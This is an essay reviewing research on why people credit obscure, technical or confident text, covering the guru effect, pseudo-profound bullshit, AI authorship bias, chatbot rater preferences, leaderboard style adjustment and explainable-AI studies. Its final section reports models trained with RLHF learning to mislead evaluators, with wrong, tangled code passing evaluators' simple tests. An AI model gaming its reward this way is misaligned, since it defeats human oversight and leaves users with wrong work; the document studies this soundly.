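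Jeff Galak and Leif Nelson made passages harder to read, partly by changing the font. According to the abstract in kitchen table math's *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013), readers thought better of the hard passages when they believed the source meant to inform rather than entertain them. Businesses may already profit from hard-to-read text. *Making information hard to read can have benefits* (2013), a Virginia Tech news release, reports that describing a service in slightly harder words or fonts can make it seem to require more skill.

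The sociology dissertation doesn't fit this explanation well. Readers presumably expect a dissertation to be difficult and informative, yet Oppenheimer's students thought its author more intelligent once the long words were gone. They may have understood enough to see that the long words added little. Oppenheimer suggests that his results may depend on having well-educated, motivated readers who could get through the vocabulary to the content. Most of Eriksson's readers probably couldn't do that with the equation. Readers usually have to understand a difficult text to know that its difficulty is needless, and someone who cannot follow a proof at all has to guess from the kind of text it is or from who wrote it.

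## The same nonsense from a scientist and from a guru

Readers who cannot follow a text can still judge it by its source. The source's influence is easiest to measure when the text is meaningless, because then the content gives nobody a good reason to believe it. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate meaningless statements attributed to two invented authorities, a scientist and a spiritual guru.

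The researchers made two statements, each three sentences long, with the New Age Bullshit Generator, a website that strings buzzwords together into grammatical sentences. Every participant read both, one from the scientist and one from the guru. The researchers varied which man got which statement, so any difference between the two texts should cancel out. The scientist was an authority on particle physics who wore an old-fashioned suit, and his words appeared on a blackboard with equations. The guru was an authority on world religions who wore robes, and his words appeared against a purple galaxy.

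Participants rated the credibility of each statement from 1 to 7. The scientist's statement scored 0.70 points higher than the guru's on average, and it scored higher in all 24 countries. For the scientist, 76% of people chose the middle of the scale or higher, compared with 55% for the guru. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.83 points, when Hoogeveen and colleagues counted only the first statement each person saw, before reading both could have revealed the study's purpose.

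The more religious people were, the higher they rated both the scientist and the guru. The researchers had instead expected religious people to prefer the guru and less religious people to prefer the scientist, with no overall winner. The guru's ratings rose more with religiosity, narrowing the scientist's lead by about 0.21 points per standard deviation, but people one standard deviation more religious than average would still favour the scientist by about half a point. One reviewer cautioned in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that conservative or authoritarian views, which often go with religiosity, may explain part of this pattern.

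These figures don't necessarily show that people worldwide are gullible. The median rating was exactly in the middle of the scale, which people may have chosen because they couldn't tell, and they had nothing to gain from a careful answer. Participants spent slightly longer on the scientist's statement (a median of 28.3 seconds, against 27.0 for the guru's) but were no better at recognising its words afterwards.

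Nobody rated the statements without a name, so it is unclear whether the scientist raised the ratings, the guru lowered them, or both. The gap varied between people mainly because they disagreed about the guru. But Hoogeveen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which nonsense seemed more profound under a famous name, such as Aristotle's or the Dalai Lama's, than under no name.

The experiment also didn't ask anyone to rate a clear statement from either man. People may trust physicists more than gurus on almost any subject. Hoogeveen and colleagues also analysed a survey of 117,191 people that involved no obscure text, and in 140 of 143 countries respondents on average trusted scientists more than traditional healers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people defer to the source, but it doesn't show that they defer more when they can't understand what the source is saying.

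### Why obscurity might help a trusted speaker

In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber complains that readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". In the French version, *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), he recalls living in the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida, where obscure writing inspired respect. He tries to explain this respect for obscurity without assuming that readers are foolish.

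He begins with ordinary conversation, where listeners assume that what a speaker says is worth the effort of understanding and use this assumption to work out what the speaker means. When a friend arrives late and says "I missed my bus", listeners take "missed" to mean that he failed to catch the bus rather than that he failed to hit it.

Listeners also expect extra meaning when a statement takes extra effort to understand. Sperber borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a critic writes that a singer produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home", instead of writing that she sang it. Readers look for a reason for the long-winded version and correctly conclude that the critic means the singing was dreadful.

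How readers respond to a confusing text depends on how much they trust its author. If the author has no particular authority, they lower their expectations and may stop trying to understand it. If they trust the author, they expect the reward to match the effort, so they keep looking for a meaning. If they still find no clear one, either the author had no good reason to be obscure or the thought was too deep to put plainly. Their trust makes the first explanation seem very unlikely, so they take the obscurity as proof of depth, and the supposed depth as proof that they were right to trust the author.

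Sperber's argument fits some of the earlier experiments fairly well. Oppenheimer's applicants had no authority, and readers blamed them for their long words. But the argument also implies that a famous author's name should help a hard text more than an easy one. Descartes's name did not have this effect in Oppenheimer's experiment, though the groups were small.

### When deference becomes circular

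Much of this deference is reasonable. Sperber imagines a girl, Lucie, whose teacher tells her that cucumbers are 95% water. Lucie thinks of water as a liquid and cucumbers as solid, so she doesn't really understand the claim, but she believes it because her teacher said it. The puzzle makes the claim worth thinking about. Many children like her later understand how a solid can be mostly water, and then they no longer need the teacher's word.

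Lucie's parents also tell her that God is everywhere. She believes this too without quite understanding it, but Sperber thinks that nobody, including theologians, ever fully understands it. Believers certain that a mystery is important interpret it in ways that confirm its importance. The two cases differ in whether anyone can eventually check the claim. A pupil who accepts a theorem without following the proof is closer to the cucumber case, since a competent mathematician can check the proof no matter who presents it.

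Trust becomes circular when people treat their existing opinion of someone as new evidence for that opinion. Sperber gives the example of a patient who expects to recover in three or four days and takes a week. If he already trusts his doctor, he counts the recovery in her favour, but if he had doubts, he counts the delay against her.

This can build up quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader is 80% sure an author is a deep thinker, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then meets a passage that makes no sense to them. If deep and shallow authors write such passages equally often, the odds should stay at 4 to 1. But suppose the reader decides the passage must be profound because of who wrote it, and then counts it as evidence that the author is deep. If truly profound passages are three times as common from deep authors, the reader will raise the odds to 12 to 1. After three such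 passages the odds are 108 to 1, and the reader's confidence has risen from 80% to 99%, even though they understood none of the passages.

The reader could reasonably guess that the passage was probably profound. But because that guess came from the author's reputation, it was a mistake to use it as evidence about the author. Readers can learn whether obscurity goes with competence only from cases that someone has checked.

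Sperber argues that the problem can get worse in a whole population, where appreciation may grow unchecked. One reader's admiration gives the next a reason to trust the author. A third reader who hears from both may count two independent opinions, even though neither person has understood the text.

Hoogeveen and colleagues defend their participants on similar grounds to Lucie's. Scientists have often been right about things that sound wrong, such as preventing a disease by injecting people with a virus, so it makes sense to give them some credit when a claim is hard to evaluate. This is a fair defence of trusting scientists about science, but it is less convincing when a particle physicist talks in New Age buzzwords.

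### Profound-sounding sentences without an author

Some people find nonsense profound even when it isn't attributed to anyone. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, built a scale from ten computer-generated sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Participants knew only that the sentences came from "relevant websites", and rated each from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound).

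In later studies the researchers added vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra, whose vocabulary had supplied many of the random sentences. They also added plainly worded motivational quotations ("A wet person does not fear the rain") and mundane remarks ("Newborn babies require constant attention"). The average ratings were as follows:

| Study | Random sentences | Chopra's tweets | Motivational quotations | Mundane remarks |
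|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | – | – |
| 3 | 2.7 (with tweets) | 2.7 (with random sentences) | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.3 | – | 3.1 | – |

An average of 2.6 is between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. In the first study, 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3. The scale probably encouraged high ratings a little, since four of its five answers describe a sentence as at least somewhat profound. The instructions also asked people to think about what each sentence might mean, which suggests that it has a meaning.

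People who did better on reasoning problems tended to rate the random sentences lower. On one set of problems, designed to tempt people into a wrong answer, the correlations were modest but consistent, ranging from −0.21 to −0.34 across the four studies. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that when reflective people can't find a meaning, they suspect the sentence rather than themselves. This habit would help anyone who checks AI output. Many readers in the jargon experiment did the opposite and decided that they weren't good at science.

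It is less clear that the scale measures an ability to detect nonsense, because some people are generous with their ratings. In the third study, 22 of the 114 participants gave unusually high ratings even to the mundane remarks, and in both the third and fourth studies people who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the motivational quotations highly. To allow for this, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the nonsense from their rating of the quotations. This difference correlated with reasoning at 0.23 in the third study. In the fourth, the correlation was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance, although it was 0.19 among those who did not report knowing who Chopra was. Good reasoners were less impressed by the nonsense, but the evidence that they were better at telling it from sense is fairly weak.

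Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, questioned whether the sentences were nonsense, arguing that a random sentence can still bring a reader insight. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade, and she found it interesting even after he told her that a computer had written it. He explains that in Buddhism "phenomena" can mean passing thoughts and emotions, which contemplating wholeness might quiet.

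Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It's still bullshit*, replied that their label depends on how someone produces a sentence, not on what a reader makes of it. They also tested one implication of Dalton's objection. If good readers were finding real meaning in the better sentences, the link between reasoning and low ratings should be weaker there, but it was stronger, at −0.36 for the five sentences people had found most profound and −0.23 for the five least profound. They suggest that reflective people may also find a meaning but realise that they supplied it themselves. That would stop Sperber's circle, because these readers would have no reason to credit the author with the meaning.

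Dalton's reading of the sentence is a good one. Someone who wants inspiration may not care whether that meaning was in the text, but someone deciding whether a proof is correct has to.

None of this shows that people reward difficulty itself. The nonsense easily outscored the mundane remarks, but nobody would expect a remark about babies to seem profound. The plain motivational quotations outscored the nonsense both times. *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2019) has a better comparison, using computer-generated abstract art. Random, mysterious titles such as *The Deaf Echo* made the art seem more profound than it did with no title, while dull titles such as *Canvas 8* did not. So vague words can raise a rating even without a trusted author. But *The Deaf Echo* is easy to read, and people may have been rewarding its suggestiveness.

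### Whether an AI gets a scientist's credit

Literary texts seem to get lower ratings when they are attributed to an AI. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style.

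Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. They chose GPT-4's passage this often:

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's writing until they were told who wrote it. Swapping the author labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and AI models' choices by 34.3 points. In a second study, 14 AI models judged passages that all 14 had written, and their bias against passages labeled as AI-written was 25.8 points.

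One of the original labels named Queneau, a celebrated writer, so his reputation could have caused some of the bias. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The bias was about as large each time. But they ran these checks only on the AI models, so some of the bias in people could still be respect for Queneau.

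Haverals and Martin think the models learned the prejudice from human culture during training, partly through the human preferences that developers use to tune them. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. They also used models available by mid-2025, and newer ones may judge differently. Still, an LLM judge that changes its verdict so readily because of a label is a poor judge of the text. Hiding the label is an easy precaution, at least where the judge can't recognise AI writing without it.

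Haverals and Martin also review earlier work on less literary texts, most of which found the same result. Readers judged the same journalism and science communication articles less competent and trustworthy when they were attributed to a machine, and people found arguments less convincing when they knew an AI had written them. The poetry readers who took a puzzling line as a sign of AI authorship seem to have had similarly low expectations.

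It would be risky to assume the same about mathematics or programming. People who think a machine has no taste, or no stake in an argument, may still trust it to calculate. A record of correct answers that others can check would also be a better reason to credit a system with mathematical ability than anyone in Haverals and Martin's study had to credit GPT-4 with Queneau's wit. If Sperber is right, a system's reputation could also affect how people read an obscure page. They would see a failure if they thought the system incompetent but might see mathematics beyond their understanding if they had come to trust it, and they could be wrong in either case. OpenAI's reputation did not have that effect on the mathematician who would have put its manuscript in the bin, but he was an expert on the problem and had less need to rely on the company's name.

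## Chatbot answers in technical language and robots that explain themselves in numbers

Checking whether a chatbot's answer is true takes more work than noticing that it sounds expert. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) suspected that paid raters therefore judge answers partly by their style. The researchers thought complex language might make the writer seem intelligent and knowledgeable, and so make the content seem true. Armstrong had proposed a similar effect in management journals, but developers also use chatbot ratings to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

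### Simple and complex answers

Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer practical questions, such as how to make sloe gin. They added hidden instructions about style to some of the requests. One was to use long words and technical terms, as if the model were an expert, and another was to use short words, as if it were talking to a child. A third was to be authoritative, and a fourth was to be hesitant.

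This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers rated their overall quality from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how complex and how assertive each answer was. Using separate groups was sensible because Hosking and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that people who checked for errors first gave those errors more weight in their overall scores. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

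Complexity correlated with rated quality at 0.53 and assertiveness at 0.68, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers that seemed complex therefore tended to get better ratings, as they should if people give credit for difficulty. The rates of factual error make that explanation less likely:

| Style requested | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers Hosking and colleagues found factually wrong |
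|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed many of the errors in the hesitant answers and most of the errors in every other style. But they marked about as many errors in the complex answers as in the simple ones. If long words had made the answers seem truer, the crowdworkers should have marked noticeably fewer errors in the complex ones.

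Hosking and colleagues also found fewer errors in the complex answers when they checked the answers themselves. A rater who took technical language as a sign of accuracy would therefore have judged slightly more accurately, like the judge in the Bayesian example whose experience of unreadable work was still a good guide. However, the cue may have been weaker than the table suggests, because chance could easily produce a gap this small. The percentages imply that Hosking and colleagues checked about 60 answers in each style and found roughly 15 wrong answers among the simple ones and 11 among the complex ones.

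Complexity didn't seem to hide factual errors either. The difference between the two columns, a rough measure of how many errors the crowdworkers missed, is about 20 percentage points for simple answers and 14 for complex ones. Complexity may have hidden repetition, though, since Hosking and colleagues found that 15.2% of the complex answers repeated themselves and crowdworkers noticed this in only 3.2%. Perhaps a repeated point is harder to spot when both versions are full of long words, but again this concerns only about nine answers.

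Assertiveness had the effect Hosking and colleagues had expected from complexity. Crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive answers than in hesitant ones, although the assertive answers contained about twice as many. This result fits Yang-Hui He's complaint about o4-mini's confident tone, but a confident answer isn't necessarily difficult to understand.

The two styles were also hard to separate. People tended to rate simple answers as less assertive and hesitant answers as less complex, so some of the apparent preference for complexity may have been a preference for confidence. How much depends on how strongly the complexity and assertiveness ratings were correlated. If the correlation between them were, hypothetically, 0.5, the correlation between complexity and quality among equally assertive answers would be about 0.30 instead of 0.53. If the two ratings correlated at 0.78, the correlation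 between complexity and quality among those answers would disappear.

People could also be describing an answer as expert because they already liked it. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this in their earlier experiment, where they sometimes showed raters an answer to a different request. The raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in them, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Deciding that an answer was bad seems to have led them to find other faults in it.

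Even without these problems, the experiment would be a limited test of how people respond to something they cannot follow, because most adults can follow a recipe for sloe gin written in technical language. The crowdworkers could also look up facts online, which would not help much with a page of unfamiliar mathematics.

### Robots that showed their numbers

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people output that few of them could interpret. (XAI, or "explainable AI", is research on making AI systems' decisions understandable.) Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that succeeded and failed with identical moves and differed only in their explanations.

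The first robot gave reasons for its moves in chatty English. The second only announced them, as in "I will move right". The third displayed unlabeled numbers. These were actual estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring, and the program behind all three robots picked the move with the highest estimate. But the numbers did not show why one move was better than another, and the participants did not know what they stood for.

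Ehsan and colleagues recruited 96 undergraduates taking a course in AI and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone ranked the robots on five qualities, with no ties allowed, and explained each ranking in writing. Both groups generally liked the robot that gave reasons best. The comparison between the other two is more interesting:

| Quality | Higher-ranked robot, AI students | Higher-ranked robot, people without AI training |
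|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Bare statements | Bare statements |
| Friendly | Bare statements | Bare statements |
| Intelligent | Numbers | No detectable difference |
| Able to do its task | No detectable difference | Bare statements |
| Deserving a second chance | No detectable difference | Bare statements |

The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the bare statements, but they thought the robot that displayed numbers was more intelligent. The people without AI training ranked that robot lower on everything except intelligence.

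Their comments help to explain why. One participant without AI training could not understand the robot's output and so "deemed it to be intelligent". Another saw an "aura of higher intelligence" in the numbers. No participant in the older experiments said so plainly that they gave credit for difficulty. Others in this group gave a different reason, saying that numbers seemed more precise and less subjective than words.

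The students were more inclined to infer that a robot displaying numbers must be using a formula or algorithm. Many also thought the numbers would help them find the fault if the robot failed, even though they could not yet say what the numbers meant. One student explained that, as an engineer, they wanted to fix things, and called numbers "concrete and objective". A small minority worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest value.

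The students were right that the robot used an algorithm, but they mistakenly thought this set it apart from the other two robots, which used the same one. The mistake is understandable, because a robot that says only "I will move right" gives little sign of having considered anything else. Unreadable numbers impressed the students more than a bare statement of the robot's next move, but they ranked the robot that gave reasons in English as more intelligent than the one that gave numbers.

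It is also hard to tell from the comments how common the reaction was. Ehsan and colleagues report that "some" of the people without AI training took their failure to understand the robot as a sign of its intelligence, but they give no count. That group's rankings show only that the numbers did not lower the robot's standing on intelligence, although they did lower it on confidence and goodwill. This is a weaker effect than being impressed, though it suggests that something about the numbers made up for their being hard to understand.

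No one had to approve or reject a robot's decision, either. The students ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that gave bare statements, but they were no more confident that it could do its task. They had watched it fail. A supervisor who sees only a system's output, and not its failures, might be less cautious.

*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), a companion paper about the same study, points out that although the researchers displayed the real values in good faith, a designer could deliberately display false ones to gain trust. The study did not test this, but invented numbers would probably have gained about as much trust from people who could not understand the real ones.

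Training in AI seems to have made Ehsan's students give the numbers more credit, whereas Eriksson's participants with degrees in mathematics or science gave his irrelevant equation none. The groups in the robot study may have differed in other ways, since people weren't randomly assigned to study AI. Still, a mathematician could see that Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with the rest of the abstract, while the AI students had learned that numbers like these usually mean something and had no way to check whether these did. A supervisor who knows a field well but cannot follow a particular proof may be in a similar position.

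### Longer explanations

A chatbot's explanation can be several paragraphs long without being hard to read. But complex answers are often long, so researchers who ignore length may confuse a preference for long answers with a preference for complex ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

The experiments on length had 179 participants, who each saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some judged answers that a version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions. The others judged answers that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 gave to multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level. The models were right between half and two-thirds of the time.

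Steyvers and colleagues asked the models for explanations at three levels of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and at three lengths. The shortest explanations had about nine words, giving only the answer and the statement of confidence. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by calculating how often participants would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants reached 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, a difference too small to show that either helped more. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which participants never saw,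 reached 75% to 78% on the same measure.

Longer explanations seem to have made people more confident in wrong and right answers alike. We would expect this pattern if people were giving credit for a feature of the text, rather than missing errors that the text hid. But Steyvers and colleagues did not measure how difficult the explanations were, and a long explanation may have been easier to follow than a terse one. They suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a cue to accuracy. They cite Oppenheimer's experiments on long words among the research that agrees with them, which is odd because his readers thought less of writers who used long words.

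Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They evidently knew too little to correct it, and those who rated their own knowledge highly were no better at judging its answers.

Participants did respond to plain statements of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated confidence roughly matched the model's own probability, people estimated more accurately whether the model was right. They still could not supply the right answer themselves, but they had a better idea of when to distrust the model's. A supervisor can use such a warning without following the rest of the explanation, provided the system's confidence is reliable.

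Length can even outweigh serious mistakes. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, and edited them where the model had not made the mistakes they wanted. Then 377 crowdworkers and 20 "expert" annotators compared answers in pairs. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no special knowledge of the questions. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo points, with every kind of answer starting at 1000:

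| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Facts correct but poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones by a modest 55 points, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. The experts rated the short correct answers well above the long flawed ones. But when both answers were correct, the experts preferred the longer one.

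These errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day and taking up "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Anyone could understand that advice, yet the crowdworkers penalized such mistakes only lightly. A high false positive rate on a difficult subject may therefore have little to do with the difficulty, because raters may accept nearly as many wrong answers on an easy subject.

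Both groups rated the badly written answers below correct ones of the same length. This allows a small comparison with the research on processing fluency, because poor grammar makes a text harder to read without making it seem learned. In Hosking and colleagues' experiments, too, people liked longer answers only up to a point, after which repetition counted against the answers.

### Explanations with nothing in them

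An explanation can also raise trust just by sounding like one. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93% agreed, almost as many as when the researcher claimed to be in a rush.

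Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people with a background in information technology to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch anyway. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten saw empty ones, such as a request for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The results, out of ten people in each group, were as follows:

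| Response | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt that they understood the algorithm after reading an empty explanation than after reading a real description, though the groups are too small for the difference between eight and six to mean much. Like the audience of the Dr Fox lecture, these participants seem to have believed that they had understood. The empty explanations clearly did not impress them by confusing them.

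The choice of salad is weaker evidence than it looks. With ten people in each group, a gap of four to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time. People given the empty explanation were also told that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal, because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise, which the people without explanations apparently did not see.

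Other studies have found no such benefit. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but bogus explanations of an AI system's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition, and those who saw the bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations, some of them random, did not raise people's reported trust in any of the systems tested, and lowered it for the most accurate one. People distrusted a system that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation it gave.

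These results may differ because empty explanations have more effect when people cannot judge the output for themselves. Many people have opinions about a Eurovision song, and most can notice when a system is nearly always wrong, but Eiband's participants could not tell whether the salad was the best lunch. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments directly compared a task people could check with one they could not.

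More recent work doesn't settle the matter. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method programs use to choose which settings to try next. People trusted the system more after seeing an explanation, whether it consisted of rules, visual displays or ordinary language. If they had trusted it more because of unfamiliar notation, the format should have mattered more.

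*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. People trusted the system less when it gave a full explanation than when it gave none, the opposite of a placebo effect. They trusted it more when it compared its action with one particular alternative than when it gave a full explanation. The paper suggests that long or overly complex explanations reduce trust, but the experiment did not vary complexity separately.

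Prior knowledge affects whether people use an explanation. *Trust Me on This* (2026) studied answers from systems that retrieve documents before replying, and found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answer. Some participants ignored the explanations when they already felt confident about the topic. This complicates supervision because the people most likely to depend on an explanation are the least able to judge it.

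### Newer models and public rankings

The experiments by Hosking, Steyvers, and Wu and Aji all used models from 2024 or earlier, and Ehsan's robots were simpler still. The systems' age matters less here than in a test of what AI can do, because the experiments studied readers' habits. But current models make different mistakes and can write fluent technical prose on subjects that few readers know, so a rater's respect for such prose could be more or less justified now than in 2023.

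Most of the evidence about newer models comes from public rankings, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. LMSYS, which runs the Chatbot Arena ranking, wondered why GPT-4o-mini did so well and Claude so badly compared with what users said elsewhere. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that style strongly affected the votes, and that the ranking changed after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

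The adjustment is a form of regression. Many rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and chooses the scores that best predict the votes. If *s* stands for a model's score, the probability that model A beats model B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

To allow for length, analysts multiply the difference in length between the two answers by a number they estimate from all the votes, then add the result to the difference in scores. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers and the added term comes to 0.4. A will then win about 60% of the votes. A ranking without the term would give A a higher score, while a ranking with it would score the models equally, because the term accounts for the extra votes A gets for length.

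Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, used this method to rank 2025 models. According to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), the ranking adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. GPT-5 Chat ranked first that September, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the Chatbot Arena adjustment to emojis and emotional tone after noticing that recent models had become more expressive. Chatbot Arena is now called Arena, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 among the models added in October 2026.

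These adjustments are useful partly because developers have a reason to exploit voters' tastes. *From Lists to Emojis* notes that models can climb such rankings by using the lists, links, bold text and emojis that evaluators favour. But the adjustments can remove too much. When a question needs a long answer, discounting length also discounts some of a good answer's merit. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with emotional tone, which may correlate with quality for reasons its analysis cannot detect.

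A computer can fairly easily measure an answer's length, formatting, emojis, tone and loading time, but none of these shows whether the voter could follow the answer. Reading-grade formulas would capture long words and sentences, but a short proof in simple words can be much harder to follow than a long article about diet. To find out whether voters in these rankings favored answers for being difficult, researchers would need to know which voters couldn't understand what they were judging, and whether the answers they voted for were right.

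## Programs trained to win approval

Voters in public rankings rate answers that nobody has checked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead used questions and programming problems with known solutions, so they could count how often people approved wrong output before and after RLHF. The training raised approval without making the models noticeably more accurate, and it made their incorrect programs harder to read.

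### What the models were rewarded for

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards, or scores, for an output. The true reward depends only on whether the output is correct. The human reward is the score a person with limited time gives it. The training reward is the score from an automatic stand-in for that person, such as a reward model.

A model can raise its training reward by exploiting a flaw in how its output is scored, even when that output would fool no one who read it. One summarising model, for instance, scored well on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues were looking for output that would earn a high reward and also fool people.

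The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they watched how people checked programs in a pilot study. Because people typically wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

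This crude reward predicted people's verdicts quite well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between actual correctness and people's verdicts. But the reward did not depend on whether anyone could read the program.

The evaluators were reasonably skilled. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 if they were certain and right, and $1 if they were certain and wrong.

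| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column gives the false positive rates. Wen and colleagues calculated them only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model did not look more convincing merely because it failed on different questions. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

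The ten programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of them made more mistakes after the model was trained. With so few people, the statistical support is borderline (4.9% against the usual 5% threshold).

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their output on 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the problem, though training on correctness alone makes output harder to read, at least in mathematics.

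### From reading to testing

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, which are small named functions that each do one job. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, which *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) defines as the number of independent paths through a function. These findings overlap because code that isn't in a helper usually ends up in the main function, where it adds paths.

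One pair of incorrect programs shows how the training affected evaluators' checking. The original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, and its structure was clear enough for the evaluator to see, without running it, that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but its loops and conditions were so tangled that the evaluator stopped trying to follow them and wrote three tests instead. The program passed all three, and the evaluator approved it.

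Programmers seem to make the same switch outside this experiment. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), 17 participants chose among AI suggestions for several tasks. They spent about 17% of their time reading the suggestions on a task that used an unfamiliar code library, compared with 32% on a task in more ordinary code. One said that seeing results helped when the code used "more jargony stuff that doesn't translate directly into words in your brain". But participants also saw the library task as a one-off, which gave them less reason to care how the code worked.

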